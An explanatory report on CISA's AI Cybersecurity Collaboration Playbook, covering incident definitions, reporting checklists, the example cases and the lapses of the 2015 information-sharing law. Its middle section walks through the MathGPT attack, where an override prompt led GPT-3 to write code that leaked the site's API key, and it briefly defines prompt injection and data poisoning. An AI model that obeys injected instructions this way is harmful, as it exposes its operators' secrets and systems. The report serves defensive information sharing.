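# CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook and the sharing of information on AI misuse

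## What the playbook is and which incidents it covers

The JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook is a US government guide to sharing information about security incidents that involve artificial intelligence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, published it on 14 January 2025. JCDC is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. CISA wrote the guide for firms that develop, supply or use AI systems. It explains how they can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency may do with their reports.

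AI can be the target of an attack, as when someone steals a model or corrupts its training data. A hacker can also use a working AI system to break into someone else's network. This second case is AI misuse, and a developer who catches a customer doing it has information that the intended victims would want. The playbook gives US companies a written procedure for sharing AI security information with the government and each other, so it might be a way to pass on such warnings. Whether it can be used for this depends partly on what CISA counts as an incident and partly on older information-sharing habits among cyber defenders.

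### How defenders share threat information

An indicator of compromise is a trace of an intrusion that other defenders can search for. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives as examples the internet address of a server that an attacker seems to be using to direct infected machines, a suspicious domain name, the subject line of a malicious email and the hash of a malicious program. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Identical files produce the same hash, so two defenders can tell that they have found the same program without sending it to each other.

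Suppose a bank finds such a program on one of its servers. Its staff compute the hash, note which address the program was contacting, and send both to other banks, which load them into their firewalls and detection tools. If the attacker then uses the same program and server against those banks, the tools block the connection and flag the file. Johnson and colleagues credit Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security with describing this as one organization's detection becoming another's prevention. They add that comparing events that look unrelated to each victim may show that they belong to one campaign, and that every firm that closes a hole leaves the attacker with fewer ways to reach the others.

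An indicator helps only while the attacker keeps using what it describes, and attackers can easily switch to a new address. Defenders therefore also share descriptions of behavior, called tactics, techniques and procedures, which cover how a group gets in, the tools it prefers and the order in which it works. Sharing also has drawbacks. Johnson and colleagues warn that a firm's security logs can reveal what it can detect, that recipients have to check whether a report is correct and relevant before acting on it, and that a high volume of reports can overwhelm a small security team.

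Many industries organize this exchange through a member-run information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Firms in one industry tend to have similar systems and face similar attackers, so they can often use an attack on a competitor to anticipate attacks on themselves.

A firm that reports a break-in usually wants a say in who hears about it. The Traffic Light Protocol serves that purpose with color labels, which the sender attaches to the information. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) has these meanings:

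| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organization who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community (by default, all cyber defenders), but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

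If a hospital sends its ISAC a warning under TLP:AMBER, the center's management may pass it to the members. A member who receives it may not forward it to other members on its own initiative. Under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the management has to ask the hospital before passing it on. The labels are not legally binding, as CISA points out, so the arrangement depends on recipients choosing to follow them.

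### CISA, the 2015 Act and JCDC

CISA, the agency, is often confused with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which has the same initials. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) abbreviates the law to "CISA 2015". The agency receives reports and acts on them, while the 2015 Act gives legal protection to companies that share certain kinds of information, chiefly "cyber threat indicators". The statute has its own definition of this term, which is not a synonym for "indicators of compromise".

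JCDC's authority comes from section 1715 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021, in which Congress established an office for joint cyber planning inside CISA. Under the U.S. Code section *Joint cyber planning office*, the office develops plans for defending against cyber operations that threaten critical infrastructure or national interests, and helps to rehearse them. Its members come from the Department of Homeland Security, Cyber Command, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office must regularly consult outsiders such as ISACs, private companies and the owners of critical systems, but the section does not require companies to respond.

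The name JCDC does not occur in the section. CISA announced the collaborative in August 2021. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative* describes its mission as leading the development of national cyber defense plans across the public and private sectors. Inside Cybersecurity listed nine initial industry partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Verizon. It also quoted Mark Montgomery of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to propose cyber policy. Montgomery thought JCDC could combine the planning office with two other bodies the commission had recommended, one for integrated operations and one for joint threat analysis. So JCDC was, from early on, a candidate for more than the planning role in the statute. Membership is voluntary and, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*, does not affect whether a company wins federal contracts.

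JCDC.AI is JCDC's planning effort for AI. CISA said in 2024 that its purpose was to build a working community of AI providers, AI security vendors and critical infrastructure operators, focused on risks to "AI-enabled systems" in that infrastructure. The phrase already suggests an emphasis on protecting AI systems.

### How the playbook came about

Specialists had noticed the lack of such a channel some years earlier. In July 2022, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford program held a workshop on attacks against machine learning systems. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), found no specialized, trusted forum where organizations could share AI incidents on a protected basis, although participants from industry and government wanted regular exchanges. Most knowledge of weaknesses in AI systems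 came from academic research, security companies or firms testing their own products. Many security teams also lacked the machine learning expertise to recognize an attack on a model. The existing AI Incident Database relied on public reports and mostly recorded failures and misuse, so it was poorly suited to confidential reports of tampering with a company's model.

Musser and colleagues acknowledged that flaws in AI systems differ from ordinary software flaws in that it can be hard to say what counts as a flaw, and repairing one may require retraining the model at great expense or may be impossible. The workshop participants nevertheless saw no need for separate processes and recommended extending the existing ones, which is also the approach CISA's playbook takes.

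CISA developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. The first took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and lasted four hours. More than 50 experts took part, from companies including OpenAI, NVIDIA, IBM and Palantir and from agencies including the FBI and the NSA. They worked through what CISA called a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, also raised the issue of misuse, saying in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that hackers could use AI tools to speed up their attacks and run them at greater scale. The exercise, however, dealt with a problem affecting an AI system rather than an attack carried out with one.

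Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco in September 2024, with a simulated incident in financial services. This time the participants had a draft of the playbook to test. They included AI companies and critical infrastructure firms that were building AI into their operations, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

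People left the first exercise with different views of how new the problem was. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would require a different playbook from the usual hack. Lucas, in *Thoughts*, a blog post on the JCDC.AI exercise, praised the event but doubted this. Lucas sees AI as a technique that hospitals, banks and security teams will each adopt, and thinks those fields' existing sharing structures can probably handle it. He objected more sharply to "information sharing" as a goal, which he found too broad to be useful. In a collaborative of this kind, a company sits beside its customers, suppliers and competitors. It may stay quiet because speaking in front of them is risky, and another channel would not remove that risk.

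In CISA's launch statement, its then director, Jen Easterly, said about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises. The contributors included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, the FBI, the NSA's AI Security Center, and the British and Australian government cyber agencies. CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cyber collaboration playbook aims to spur information-sharing* described the release as a last push before the change of administration six days later. Easterly promised regular updates.

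### The definition of an incident

The playbook's central term is "AI cybersecurity incident". It covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, now or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any other system that the AI system enables or creates, or information on any of these systems. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST workshop slides, reproduces this definition.

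Under the phrase "actually or imminently jeopardizes", an event can count as an incident before it causes any damage. For example, if a stranger has obtained a password to the server that holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the company has an incident to report even if no one has copied a file.

"Without lawful authority" excludes events that the owner or the law permits, such as an attack by testers the company has hired. The phrase is also broader than the test in much of US anti-hacking law, which depends on unauthorized access to a computer. Many attacks on AI need no such access, as Musser and colleagues observed, because the attacker can send the model a hostile input, as any user could. The playbook's definition does not require unauthorized access, but it leaves some room for argument about when someone typing into a public chatbot has gone beyond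 what the law allows.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three classic properties of a secure system. Raunak and Cihon list attacks that fit the definition, and most sort fairly easily under one of the three:

- Confidentiality fails when someone steals a model, or questions it cleverly enough to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.
- Integrity fails when someone poisons the training data. It also fails under prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them.
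- Availability fails when an attack on the underlying cloud service takes the system down.

The loosest phrase is "enabled and/or created by the AI system". If an AI assistant can operate a company's booking software, that software is plausibly a system the AI enables. On a literal reading, a program written by a coding model is a system the AI created, so a break-in there would count even if nobody had attacked the model. CISA may not have intended this reading, but it would bring more software under the clause as models write more code.

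The definition also refers only to an "occurrence" and doesn't mention an attacker, so it might seem to cover a model that corrupts its owner's database by mistake. Raunak and Cihon, however, use the definition for "adversarial compromise" and put malfunctions in another category.

### What CISA left out

According to CISA's fact sheet, the playbook is not intended to cover AI safety, meaning risks to human life, health, property or the environment. Organizations are to handle those risks through their own procedures. The playbook also excludes fairness and ethics. A single event can involve both cybersecurity and safety. If an attacker poisons a model that helps a hospital read scans, the tampering is an AI cybersecurity incident, but the hospital handles the danger to patients through its own emergency process.

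The playbook sets no policy, requires no action, and does not change existing legal obligations, so a company that must report a breach under another rule still has to do so.

Neither the playbook's definition nor its list of exclusions mentions AI misuse. Axios' *Feds debut plan for reporting AI security threats* described the playbook at its release as a plan for sharing details of threats "targeting AI models". Raunak and Cihon distinguish attacks on AI systems, in which AI is the object, from incidents in which AI is the subject. They adopt the playbook's definition only for attacks on AI systems, and propose a new category, "AI-induced incidents", for cases in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm without any compromise of its security.

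That category is broader than AI misuse because it also includes accidents, such as a model inventing facts or encouraging a user's delusions. Its deliberate cases are the relevant ones here. One is a state actor running offensive cyber operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Another is distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the answers of the first. A hostile actor can use this to obtain a version without safeguards. The line between misuse and attacks can be thin. Raunak and Cihon classify hostile distillation as misuse but model theft as an attack, though both can leave the developer with much the same loss.

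## How information is reported, checked and passed on

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) includes a completed incident report as a model for companies. The report describes a January 2023 attack on MathGPT, a public website that solved math problems.

### The attack on MathGPT

The website MathGPT answered math questions using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was poor at exact arithmetic but better at writing programs to do it. The site therefore had GPT-3 write a short Python program for each question, then ran the program and displayed it with the answer. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, describes an attack on the site. The attacker suspected that the site would run any code the model wrote, and confirmed this with a prompt that told the model to ignore its instructions and do something harmless. A similar prompt then produced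 code that listed the server's environment variables, which are settings that a computer passes to its programs. These included MathGPT's API key, the secret string that gave the site access to GPT-3. With the key, the attacker could have used up the site's budget for queries. The attacker also carried out a denial-of-service attack, which can take a site offline.

The attacker in CISA's example report was Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, whose work MITRE classes as an "exercise". Stumpp disclosed the results to the teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the platform it ran on, and they filtered certain prompts and replaced the key. MITRE's summary mentions no prior permission, so it is debatable whether the test was an incident under the playbook's phrase "without lawful authority".

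### Three ways to reach CISA

Under the playbook, MathGPT's operators could have reported this to CISA by sending JCDC an email marked to show how CISA may handle the information. Email is the main channel for JCDC's partners, and companies outside the collaborative can use it too.

CISA also has a vulnerability disclosure page, which it wants people to use instead of email for any demonstration of a flaw that is not yet widely known. A working demonstration is close to a set of instructions for an attack, so it needs more careful handling than a description.

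The last channel is the incident form on CISA's website, which sends reports over an encrypted connection. CISA uses the form for cyber incidents in general, so the sender has to type details about the AI system into free-text boxes. This is good enough for a single report, but it would make it harder for an analyst to find every report about one version of a model, because senders may describe the same model differently. CISA asks partners who use the form to email a JCDC representative as well.

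In a short first checklist on handling, the sender states what feedback it wants from CISA, which Traffic Light Protocol label applies, who may receive the information, and whether CISA should hide the source. Specifying recipients is useful because the labels do not distinguish between the companies, federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign partners with which CISA may share reports. MathGPT's operators, for example, might have chosen TLP:GREEN, which would let the warning circulate among cyber defenders, and asked CISA to withhold the site's name. They might also have asked whether anyone else had reported the same trick.

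### The incident checklist

A second, much longer checklist covers the incident itself. It has nine headings and about 60 items, and CISA welcomes reports that leave some of them out. Most of the items would suit any break-in:

| Heading | Ordinary cyber data | Specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Whether it is an incident, an attempt or a vulnerability; where the information came from; how certain it is | None |
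| First detection | Way in, indicators of compromise, times, screenshots | None |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, other flaws of critical concern, public demonstrations | None |
| Affected AI artifacts and systems | Programming interfaces, libraries, underlying software | Model name, version, design and source; training data; developer; connected agent or copilot platforms |
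| Affected users or victims | Industry, location, lost data, severity, number of users | Outside systems the model could reach directly |
| Broader impacts | Spread through the network, stolen data, effects on business and suppliers | Little, apart from the origin of data |
| Mitigations | Status, type of response | Restoring or updating a model |
| Attribution | Attacker's identity, tools and techniques, defenses evaded | Type of attack on the AI, with its ATLAS technique |
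| Technical data and analysis | Links to known malware or servers, traces left on machines | The adversarial prompt and the model's response |

Roughly ten items on the form are specific to AI, so an ordinary security team could complete much of it without machine learning expertise, which many such teams lacked when Musser and colleagues studied the problem. But in a case like MathGPT, the few AI items matter most. A warning that someone attacked a math website is of little use to another company. If the warning also includes the prompt, the response and the fact that the site ran code written by GPT-3, the other company can check whether its own product runs model-written code and try the prompt on it.

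In the items on certainty, the sender says whether it saw the activity itself or heard about it from another organization, and whether the activity is confirmed as malicious or only suspicious. A small security team that receives the report can use these answers to decide which warnings to look at first.

Under attribution, CISA asks senders to cite, where they can, techniques from ATLAS and from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Each technique has a number, so two companies can see that they suffered the same kind of attack even if they describe it differently. MITRE breaks the MathGPT case into steps numbered this way, including the hostile prompts, the use of the Python interpreter and the theft of an unprotected credential.

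### The gaps in the model report

CISA's completed report on MathGPT lists the training data, the software details and the connected systems as "Unknown/Not Willing to Share". MathGPT's operators used OpenAI's model through a programming interface, so they had no way to know what OpenAI had trained it on. Any company that builds a product on another firm's model will have the same gap in its report.

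The other two omissions are more serious. The attack worked because the model's output went straight to a Python interpreter on a machine that also held a secret key. Anyone judging whether their own product is at risk would want to know how the system's parts connect, which MITRE's public entry explains.

The wording also doesn't distinguish between a company that doesn't know what its model can reach and one that knows but won't tell, though CISA would presumably want to. CISA could help the first company find out, and might offer the second a stricter label or promise to hide the source. CISA has a sensible reason to accept such answers, since reporting is voluntary and a thin report is better than none. But a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from the example that CISA expects these boxes to stay empty.

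### Sharing before an incident

CISA wants partners to share information "early and often", without waiting for an attack, because AI systems are complex and the root cause of a problem can be hard to find. The playbook has seven categories for this routine exchange, covering information such as malicious activity, trends, assessments and forthcoming publications. For example, a security company about to publish a study of a hacking group could send JCDC a copy first, so that defenders have time to prepare before the hackers learn that someone has noticed them. CISA also encourages partners to propose technical discussions of new threats and to share what they learn from reviewing past incidents.

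The playbook's example of early sharing is the case of Clearview AI, whose facial recognition tool searches publicly available photos and has customers in law enforcement. In April 2020, researchers at the security firm spiderSilk got into the company's private code repository. It required a password, but a configuration mistake let anyone register an account. The repository contained working credentials, copies of the company's applications, and keys to cloud storage with 70,000 video samples. MITRE points out that an intruder with access to training data could make the finished system misidentify people, but its record of the incident describes no such tampering.

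A warning at that stage could have prompted other AI companies to check who could register for their own repositories, a check that requires no knowledge of facial recognition. MITRE similarly concludes that AI systems depend on ordinary security measures such as limited access rights and multi-factor authentication. The case gives some support to Lucas's view that existing sharing structures can handle much of AI security.

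### What CISA does with a report

When a report arrives, CISA's staff triage it, check it and combine it with related information. They remove indicators that turn out to be harmless. For example, a log from an infected machine might list both the attacker's server and an ordinary software update service, and a company that blocked both addresses would stop receiving updates. The staff also remove victims' identities. They then add CISA's own data, which may link the report to events elsewhere.

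CISA feeds the resulting indicators into detection systems and may block computers on federal agencies' networks from connecting to malicious domains. It also shares the information with other governments and companies as far as the label allows. It may publish its findings or go back to its partners when a case needs further analysis.

The MathGPT report would have contained little that the automated part of this process could use. Stumpp typed prompts into a public website, and MITRE's summary mentions no malicious file or domain that others could have blocked. CISA's analysts could still have written a warning for developers whose products run code written by a language model, advising them to prevent that code from accessing secret keys.

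Hiding the victim's identity might have been harder, because few websites were probably using GPT-3 to turn math questions into Python in early 2023. A reader who knew the field might have guessed the name from the description alone. The details that make an AI report useful to others can also identify the company that sent it, which gives a cautious company a reason to leave them out.

### Enhanced coordination

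Some threats require several organizations to act at once, which CISA calls enhanced coordination. CISA lists eight kinds of action it can take, separately or together. These include finding and notifying victims, sharing detection tools, exposing an attacker's methods, and working with others against the servers an attacker uses.

The playbook illustrates this with an attack on PyTorch, a software library for building AI models. The preview version of PyTorch relied on a smaller package called torchtriton. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious program with the same name to the Python Package Index, a public software collection. When developers installed the preview on Linux, their installation tool fetched the malicious program instead of the real package, which exposed sensitive information from their machines. This continued from 25 to 30 December, when PyTorch announced the problem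 and began renaming and removing the package. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown.

The people at risk were developers at many organizations, and some of them would not have seen PyTorch's announcement. As coordinator, CISA could give defenders the hash of the malicious file and warn organizations that appeared to have installed it, while the package index took the file down and PyTorch repaired its own software. PyTorch handled the incident two years before the playbook existed, so the case illustrates the procedure but is not evidence of how well it works.

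In all three examples, the target was the AI system or the software around it. Stumpp attacked an application built on GPT-3, the Clearview mistake exposed an AI company's code and data, and the PyTorch attacker targeted people who build models. All three are in ATLAS, which may partly explain why they were chosen. None involves AI misuse, so a developer that wanted to report misuse would have to adapt the checklist without an example to follow.

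### Use and revision since January 2025

Easterly promised regular updates, but as of early December 2026 there is no public sign of a revised edition. There is also no public sign of a case that companies handled under the playbook, or of a count of the reports it has produced. CISA's web page on its AI exercises mentions only the two from 2024 and describes the playbook as something the agency will write.

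A lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody uses the channel. Companies send reports in confidence and can ask CISA to hide their identity, so a successful case might never become public. But an annual total of reports would at least show whether the channel is active, without exposing anyone.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, separate guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The reporting stage has three voluntary practices: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The playbook, by contrast, concentrates on circulating information among partners.

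Some information about AI misuse does reach CISA. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, a CISA alert dated 30 November 2026, says the agency responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of a break-in. The targets included federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. But victims can report these break-ins like any others, without using the playbook or knowing which model the attacker used, so the alert is not evidence that AI developers have been warning CISA about their customers.

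In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report from GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, several experts still named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. GAO listed better sharing of cyber threat information among 16 options for policymakers. The experts were discussing the difficulties of defenders who use AI tools, a wider subject than the playbook, so their complaint does not show how well CISA's procedure works.

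## Legal protection, participation and government bodies since the playbook

When CISA published the playbook in January 2025, the 2015 Act limited the legal risk for companies that sent reports to the agency. The Act expired less than nine months later. Congress has since extended it three times, each time for less than eight months. CISA has also lost many of its staff.

### What the 2015 Act protects

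A company that discovers an attack has legal reasons to keep quiet. Its customers could sue if the warning reveals something about them, and comparing notes with competitors can look like collusion. A journalist might get hold of a report to the government through a public-records request, or a regulator might use it to open a case. The 2015 Act reduces these risks, but the protection depends partly on who receives the information:

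| Protection | Effect | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Bars lawsuits over the sharing itself | Reports to the government and to other companies |
| Antitrust | Lets competitors exchange threat information without breaking competition law | Exchanges between companies |
| Privilege and trade secrets | Lets a company share material without giving up its right to keep it confidential | Reports to the federal government |
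| Public-records requests | Exempts the information from federal and state disclosure laws | Information held by government |
| Regulatory use | Stops agencies from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, though it may inform new cybersecurity rules | Information held by government |

Lawyers often direct the investigation of a break-in, and a company that shares the findings with outsiders may lose the privilege that lets it withhold them in court. The Act removes that risk for reports to the federal government, but not for reports to other companies.

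The legal protections cover sharing information about an attack, but not the failures that allowed it. If a hospital's carelessness lets hackers steal patient records, patients cannot sue it for warning other hospitals, but they can still sue over the theft. A regulator can also take action against the hospital using evidence other than the information it shared.

Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. Privacy was a primary concern when Congress debated the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), but recent inspector general reviews have found no personal information shared in violation of it.

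The Act applies only to cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a hacker's probing of a network, a security flaw or a method of exploiting one. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat. In the MathGPT case, the hostile prompt would probably count as an indicator, and the filter that blocked similar prompts as a defensive measure. But CISA's checklist also has boxes for a model's design and training data, which often aren't needed to describe an attack. The playbook's routine exchanges also include trends and assessments, and an analyst's forecast of what hackers will try next year may well fall outside the Act. A cautious company would therefore have to check each item in a report.

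The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He told Allison Mollenkamp, for Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), that one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that he would still like Congress to add terms for activities such as distillation attacks. Distilling a model may only involve asking it many questions through ordinary accounts, so lawyers could disagree about whether that exploits a security flaw.

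### The lapses and the December 2026 deadline

The Act's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. When Congress reopened the government in November, it revived the Act until 30 January 2026. The Act lapsed again for a few days before a spending law of 3 February extended it to 30 September. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

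A long renewal has support in both parties. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a version that would last through 2035. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills with the same end date. One of them would also have retroactively protected companies for information they shared during the first lapse. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials also want a straightforward extension.

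The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee. He will support a long renewal only if Congress also adopts an amendment to stop the government from trying to restrict speech. He gave Roll Call the example of officials sending the FBI to Twitter's headquarters to threaten the company. He also objects to past efforts by CISA, the agency, to influence how social media companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed on free speech. Peters accused Paul of conflating the agency with the law. Paul's amendment has little to do with threat indicators, but other senators want the renewal bill, which gives him leverage to get the amendment adopted.

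Industry groups have tried to bypass the committee. On 1 November 2026, 35 of them, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. They argued that AI shortens the time between finding a weakness and attacking it, so defenders need to share information faster, and that legal certainty helps them do so. The House version of the bill contains the extension but the Senate version does not, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The groups want the law extended to 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

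As of early December, there is no public sign that Congress has renewed the Act past 11 December. Government funding runs out the same day, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that lawmakers expected another stopgap until February or March. That bill could also extend the Act, as earlier ones did.

In January 2027, Democrats will take control of both houses and Paul will lose the committee chair. Peters is retiring, but the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored one of his bills. A long renewal therefore looks more likely in 2027 than it did in 2026. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal with the current wording, which would give Congress time to update the law for AI.

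### Participation in Automated Indicator Sharing

The best public figures on companies' willingness to share with CISA come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the agency started in 2016. A participant connects its server to CISA's, and the two exchange indicators in a format that security software can read. A malicious internet address can then reach a company's firewall automatically.

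The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security counted the participants and the information they exchanged. These figures are from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Federal participants | Non-federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
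| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Total participation fell by 65% from its 2020 peak, although it recovered slightly in 2024. The volume of information depended heavily on single contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing, and rose again when a private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024. That platform supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the collection for federal agencies.

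The count of participants probably understates how many organizations the service reaches, because the platform passes on data from its own customers and a participating ISAC can relay warnings to its members. But if the platform left, the volume of shared data could collapse again, as it did in 2022.

The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value, since a few good ones can be more useful than many outdated ones. The private participants whom the DHS Office of Inspector General interviewed called the service useful, but only ten of the 135 participants it approached gave feedback, and none of the ten was a federal agency. The inspector general blamed the low numbers partly on inadequate outreach by CISA, which was still working on a recruitment strategy.

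These figures show that legal protection was not enough to keep companies in a federal program, because participation fell by two thirds while the 2015 Act was fully in force. They do not show how many companies would use the playbook, because they stop in 2024, before it came out, and because JCDC is a different channel. JCDC receives written reports and holds discussions, so a company that drops an automated feed because it has bought a better one might still email JCDC about a serious attack.

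The service costs about $1 million a month to run. Just before the first lapse, CISA said the service would stay online even if the law expired, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025). But the agency had no finished plan for the longer term, and it promised the inspector general an evaluation of costs and benefits by the end of June 2026.

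The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require some companies, such as cybersecurity firms and cloud providers, to share threat information. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, already requires certain organizations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. A similar mandate for threat information would probably produce more reports. But the 2022 law deals with occasional reports to the government after an event, whereas the 2015 Act supports a continual exchange among companies and the government. Companies that must report might also volunteer little beyond the minimum.

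### Whether companies need the protection

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, has concluded that the legal protection is unnecessary. Other laws and policies provide some of the same protection. In 2014, before Congress passed the Act, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2002 law also protects some information about critical infrastructure from public-records requests when companies submit it voluntarily.

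The lapses were a rough test of the question. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term extension. His member companies already share regularly, so he would probably have noticed a sharp drop among them.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, disagrees and wants Congress to renew the Act, as do experts whom GAO consulted for its November 2026 report. Supporters of renewal usually argue that without the protections, companies would share less and the government would again know too little about current threats. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the market for cybersecurity services could collapse without the Act, because it explicitly authorizes one company to monitor another's systems. That warning seems too strong for a short lapse, since the market survived six weeks without the law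 in 2025.

Six weeks is too short to settle the matter, however. Companies with contracts and staff already in place had good reason to expect that Congress would restore the law, so many could carry on as before. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. That would especially hurt the playbook, because many AI developers and companies that build on their models have never shared threat information. A start-up whose lawyer is seeing CISA's checklist for the first time has more reason to wait than a bank with a long-standing ISAC membership, which can probably manage without the Act for a while.

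### CISA's reduced capacity

Much of the work the playbook assigns to CISA needs people, especially when a report, like the one on MathGPT, contains little that software can use. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, which is likely to impair the handling of AI reports more than the automated feed.

Daniel noticed that CISA was sending fewer alerts and attributed this to lower "staffing and dollars" for federal cybersecurity. The White House has asked for deeper cuts to the agency. Starks (2026) reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that the incoming Democratic majority plans aggressive oversight of CISA's budget. However, experienced analysts will be harder to replace than lost funding.

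CISA still issues some warnings, including its November alert on AI agents, but the White House left it out of the AI task force announced in October 2026. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the group, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The day after the announcement, Geller noted CISA's absence in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). A month later CISA was still not included, and experts told Geller that without it the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators on AI security (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

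Those operators may soon have another place to send reports. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters story summarized in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such attacks are AI misuse, which the playbook does not mention. If the task force sets up its own channel, it will have to build relationships like those CISA already has with these organizations, or ask CISA for help.

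### Who should run AI sharing

Before it set up the task force, the White House had called for an ISAC for AI (the AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the center, which would share warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure. Officials were still discussing it in February 2026, and there is no public sign that it has opened since. ISACs are normally run by their members, so one led by a government department would be unusual.

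Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, appeared in July 2026. Experts have expressed doubts about it, and it overlaps with CISA's existing vulnerability disclosure page. A vulnerability clearinghouse covers only part of what the playbook does. It can help a software maker learn of a flaw and fix it, but a company in the middle of a break-in also needs to know who the attacker is, what else the attacker has reached and which other companies are in danger.

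One option is to use existing bodies such as the IT-ISAC, the center for information technology companies. Its members have already agreed on rules for handling each other's information, and many AI developers are technology companies that would fit in easily. Lucas also argues for using existing structures. The weakness of this approach is that hospitals, banks and power companies can all use the same model. If the health ISAC learns of a prompt that makes the model leak data, someone has to tell the other industries.

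A federal center could do that, and could add what intelligence agencies know about the attackers. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that would give CISA this responsibility. The report recommends that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services and a clear contact in government, but it would also give more work to an agency that has lost staff. A federal center also depends on annual budgets and on companies' trust in the government, and Paul's dispute with CISA shows that this trust can become a partisan issue.

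Some companies would rather take the lead themselves. In May, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) described the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a coalition that wants to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. Leading AI developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum. Industry bodies can keep working through a government shutdown, but they choose their own members, so a small hospital that belongs to none of them may never receive their warnings.

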